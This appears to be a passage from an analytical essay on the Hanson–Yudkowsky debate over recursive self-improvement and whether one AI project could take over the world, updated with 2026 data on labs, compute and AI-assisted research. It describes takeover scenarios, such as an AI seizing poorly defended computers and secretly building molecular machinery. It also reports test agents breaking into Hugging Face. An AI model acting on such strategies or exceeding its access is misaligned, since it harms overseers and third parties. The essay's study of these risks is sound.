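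He applied the same distinction to the history of life. Natural selection produced butterflies and cats, but its products almost never changed how it worked. Sexual reproduction was one of the rare exceptions, because it gave selection new combinations of genes to act on. Human brains then produced science and industry, but they have changed little since the invention of farming. Each process was also far faster than the one before it. Evolution needs hundreds of generations to do anything, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

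A self-improving AI would be the first designer able to redesign every part of itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow, who covers distance linearly at a constant speed but exponentially if his speed is proportional to the distance already covered. He expected a weak AI's progress to be flat, because it could not usefully rewrite itself, but expected any AI above some threshold to improve explosively.

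An obvious objection is that improvements get harder to find. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky called this possibility an "intelligence fizzle", in which gains rise only with the logarithm of the mental work done. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3, a million bring a gain of only 6. Even millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish little more than one copy. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution had not met such a barrier, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He conceded that this was an extreme simplification. It is also only indirect evidence about software, because steps that are easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa.

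Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out himself, which few others had adopted or tested, while economists had spent decades studying which innovations raise growth rates. Yudkowsky objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion. He argued that someone who had seen only lifeless planets could not have predicted squirrels by extending past trends, but might, in principle, have predicted them from knowledge of how atoms behave.

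Neither man's evidence was strong. Hanson relied on two well-documented changes in growth rate and some more speculative earlier ones. Yudkowsky had a mechanism but no measurement showing where his threshold lay. Hanson had also pointed out, in an exchange that June, that Yudkowsky's theory dealt with how fast growth would be but did not yet explain how unevenly it would be shared, since explosive progress might take place in one basement or in ten thousand companies.

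Yudkowsky's main example of an uneven result was the first molecule that copied itself. Everything now alive descends from it, and it never had to trade with anything around it, because nothing else on Earth was searching for better designs. This comparison supports a local takeover only if the first self-improving AI is similarly alone. If there were several capable projects, it would have rivals that were also searching. Yudkowsky thought such rivals would share less than Engelbart had shared with his fellow scientists, because projects whose AIs had different values would be in a competition that only one could win. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out of them.

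### How fast one project would have to grow

In 2008 the world economy produced about $50 trillion a year. Suppose a project produces $50 million a year, a millionth as much, and doubles every *d* years. It overtakes the rest of the world after *t* years, where

t × (1/d − 1/15) = log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

The left side is how many more times the project doubles than the world does in that time. Closing a millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings.

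| Time taken to overtake the world | Project's doubling time | Growth rate relative to the world's |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 16 months | 11 times |
| 10 years | 6 months | 31 times |
| 1 year | 18 days | 300 times |
| 1 week | 8 hours | 16,000 times |

Overtaking the world in a year requires a doubling time of 18 days, which is within the range Hanson predicted for the next economic era. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that such growth was possible, but they disagreed about whether one project could grow that fast while everyone else kept doubling every fifteen years.

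Leaks make it much harder for the project to overtake the world. If four-fifths of its extra growth reached everyone else, through reverse-engineered products, departing employees and published papers, the project would have to double every 36 days instead of every six months to overtake the world in ten years. By then the rest of the world would be doubling every 45 days, so the result would look much more like Hanson's general speed-up than a takeover.

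The calculation sets a higher standard than Yudkowsky's argument required. A project could overpower the world without out-producing it if its AI could design a decisive weapon or disable other people's computers. In his scenario, the AI needs only enough of a lead to build molecular machinery before anyone notices, so the project's secrecy would matter more than its size.

### A machine in a basement

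When Goertzel published his essay on the "Scary Idea", Hanson (2010) returned to this scenario in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He doubted that "one unnoticed machine in a basement" could take over a world like ours within a month. Even if one could, he thought it very unlikely that its creators would have constrained it with a provably friendly design. He thought it even less likely that the design would come from a small team that kept its work secret for fear of helping reckless builders.

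This objection applied to SIAI's plan as much as to its warning. The plan depended on a small group being able to build the decisive machine, and on that group, or one that listened to SIAI, solving Friendliness first. If the chance of a basement takeover is 1 per cent, and the chance that a secretive team would supply the winning design in time is also 1 per cent, the team's work saves the world in one case out of 10,000. Yudkowsky could answer that the team's chance of success depends on how many people work on the problem, and that giving up would reduce it to zero.

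In one sense, Hanson himself expected a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI. He thought machine intelligence would probably cause the world economy to speed up suddenly, and that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who do things we dislike. He saw little point in trying to prevent this any time soon, because he thought the world government it would require was more dangerous. He was also fairly relaxed about descendants with different values, since ours differ from our ancestors'.

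If Hanson was right about leaks, a careless hobbyist was not much of a danger to the world, because the hobbyist's machine would be one of many. The danger would come from what all the builders did together, so persuading any one of them to stop would make little difference.

### From small groups to large laboratories

Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that two programmers could start work on a seed AI. DeepMind and OpenAI began as the kind of small group that the early debate was about. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after Legg co-founded it. OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and later set up a commercial arm to raise money. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

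*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on the automation of AI research, reports that each of the leading American laboratories now employs thousands of people, though fewer than ten thousand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At the lower rate, a group of ten would grow to more than 5,000 people in nine years.

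The computation used to train notable models grew faster still, increasing four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. At fourfold growth a year, a team that kept the same computers would fall behind by a factor of about a million in ten years. Data centres are now large enough to provoke local opposition, which ended at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers abandoned projects worth $85 billion.

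Hibbard's 2003 forecast that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs has held up well so far, but Hanson's guess that scanned human brains would come first has not. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both pictured the alternative to scanned brains as hand-coded AI. Developers instead train the successful systems on huge amounts of data, which is closer to the brute-force route that Yudkowsky had feared.

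Better algorithms still gave small teams some hope of winning, but the large laboratories had access to the same algorithms and used them on much larger machines. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic improvements reduced the computation needed to match the training results of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. A hobbyist can therefore repeat on one processor what would once have taken 700.

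Some of the improvements also work better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress made the initial training of models 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the largest. At those rates, a small team would gain a factor of about 8 over five years and a large laboratory a factor of about 98. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until its owner had enough computers to run it.

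The absence of a powerful small-scale algorithm may also partly reflect where people have searched, which would leave more room for Yudkowsky's concern. Laboratories that expected to have ever more computers had much more reason to look for methods that suited large machines than small ones. Small groups face a further disadvantage because research itself uses a great deal of computing power. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A team with few computers may therefore be unable to find out whether its idea is good.

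### Whether AI is now improving itself

Laboratories have begun to use AI for the work that Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to do. The news article *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80 per cent of the company's code. The share was under 5 per cent before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less.

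How much the laboratories benefit from AI is harder to determine than how much they use it. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a wider METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. More code may not bring a proportional increase in progress, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The models often outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but they still do badly at complex debugging.

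Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, asked whether the gains are large enough to sustain themselves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The condition is close to the threshold that Yudkowsky described in 2008, and it requires that

return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

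They set the first term at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on improving them both seemed to be growing about threefold a year. For the last term they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one scale. Multiplying a model's effective computing power by about 2.7, through better algorithms or more chips, has added about 6.5 points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 per cent.

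Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with the preview of Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had no effect on research productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, each point raised it by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

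In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, this result corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6, because at 9 per cent each point of improvement eventually leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point. A one-point gain therefore never adds up to more than 2.5 points. The feedback more than doubles the effect of outside improvements but dies away without them. Progress can still be very fast as long as companies keep adding chips and staff.

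The estimate could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely exaggerated, and if the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 per cent. Research needs experiments as well as labour, so making researchers faster speeds up the whole process by less.

It could also hide a recent change, because it averages over more than a year. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first twelve points, then from 1.5 to 4 times the original level over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 28 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a later note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

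Even an acceleration that passed the threshold might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. A hundredfold improvement reduces the total to $50.5 million, and no further improvement to that process can take it below $50 million. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too. In the economists' model, a machine that can design better machines does not necessarily set off the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

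An AI might also become superhuman at research that improves AI without becoming as good at other things. A system can practise making programs faster almost without limit because the results are easy to check, whereas checking whether a new drug works takes much longer. Yudkowsky's scenario requires ability in both kinds of work, since his AI goes from rewriting its software to designing molecular factories within days.

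Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In 2025 a group of experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and a group with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The company is thus warning about something it is helping to bring about, as SIAI did when it planned to build a seed AI.

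### Leads and open models

The record since 2008 fits Hanson's account of leaks better than it fits a local takeover. Several laboratories have stayed fairly close to one another in capability, and some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best models.

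How much a four-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If an AI's useful ability doubles every year, a laboratory four months ahead has a system 1.26 times as capable as its competitor's. If ability doubles every month, the system is 16 times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in power. The fact that today's competitors are close is therefore weaker evidence against a local takeover than it looks, because Yudkowsky expected the gap to open only after the feedback passed its threshold.

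Open-weight models let small groups take part again. A hobbyist in 2009 had to invent a general problem-solver, whereas one in 2026 can download a capable model and change what it does. The model's original developer no longer controls what people do with it, though this does not put the hobbyist ahead of a laboratory with a newer model and far more computers. The leaks Hanson described make it harder for one group to take over, but they also increase the number of groups able to do serious damage. If a single misuse of a model could be catastrophic, a four-month lag gives everyone else four months to prepare.

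So far, large budgets have not kept laboratories from losing control of their systems during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI is not an amateur in the everyday sense, but by 2025 Yudkowsky had extended his charge to the largest companies. A hobbyist with a weaker model and fewer computers could make the same kind of mistake, though probably not on the same scale.
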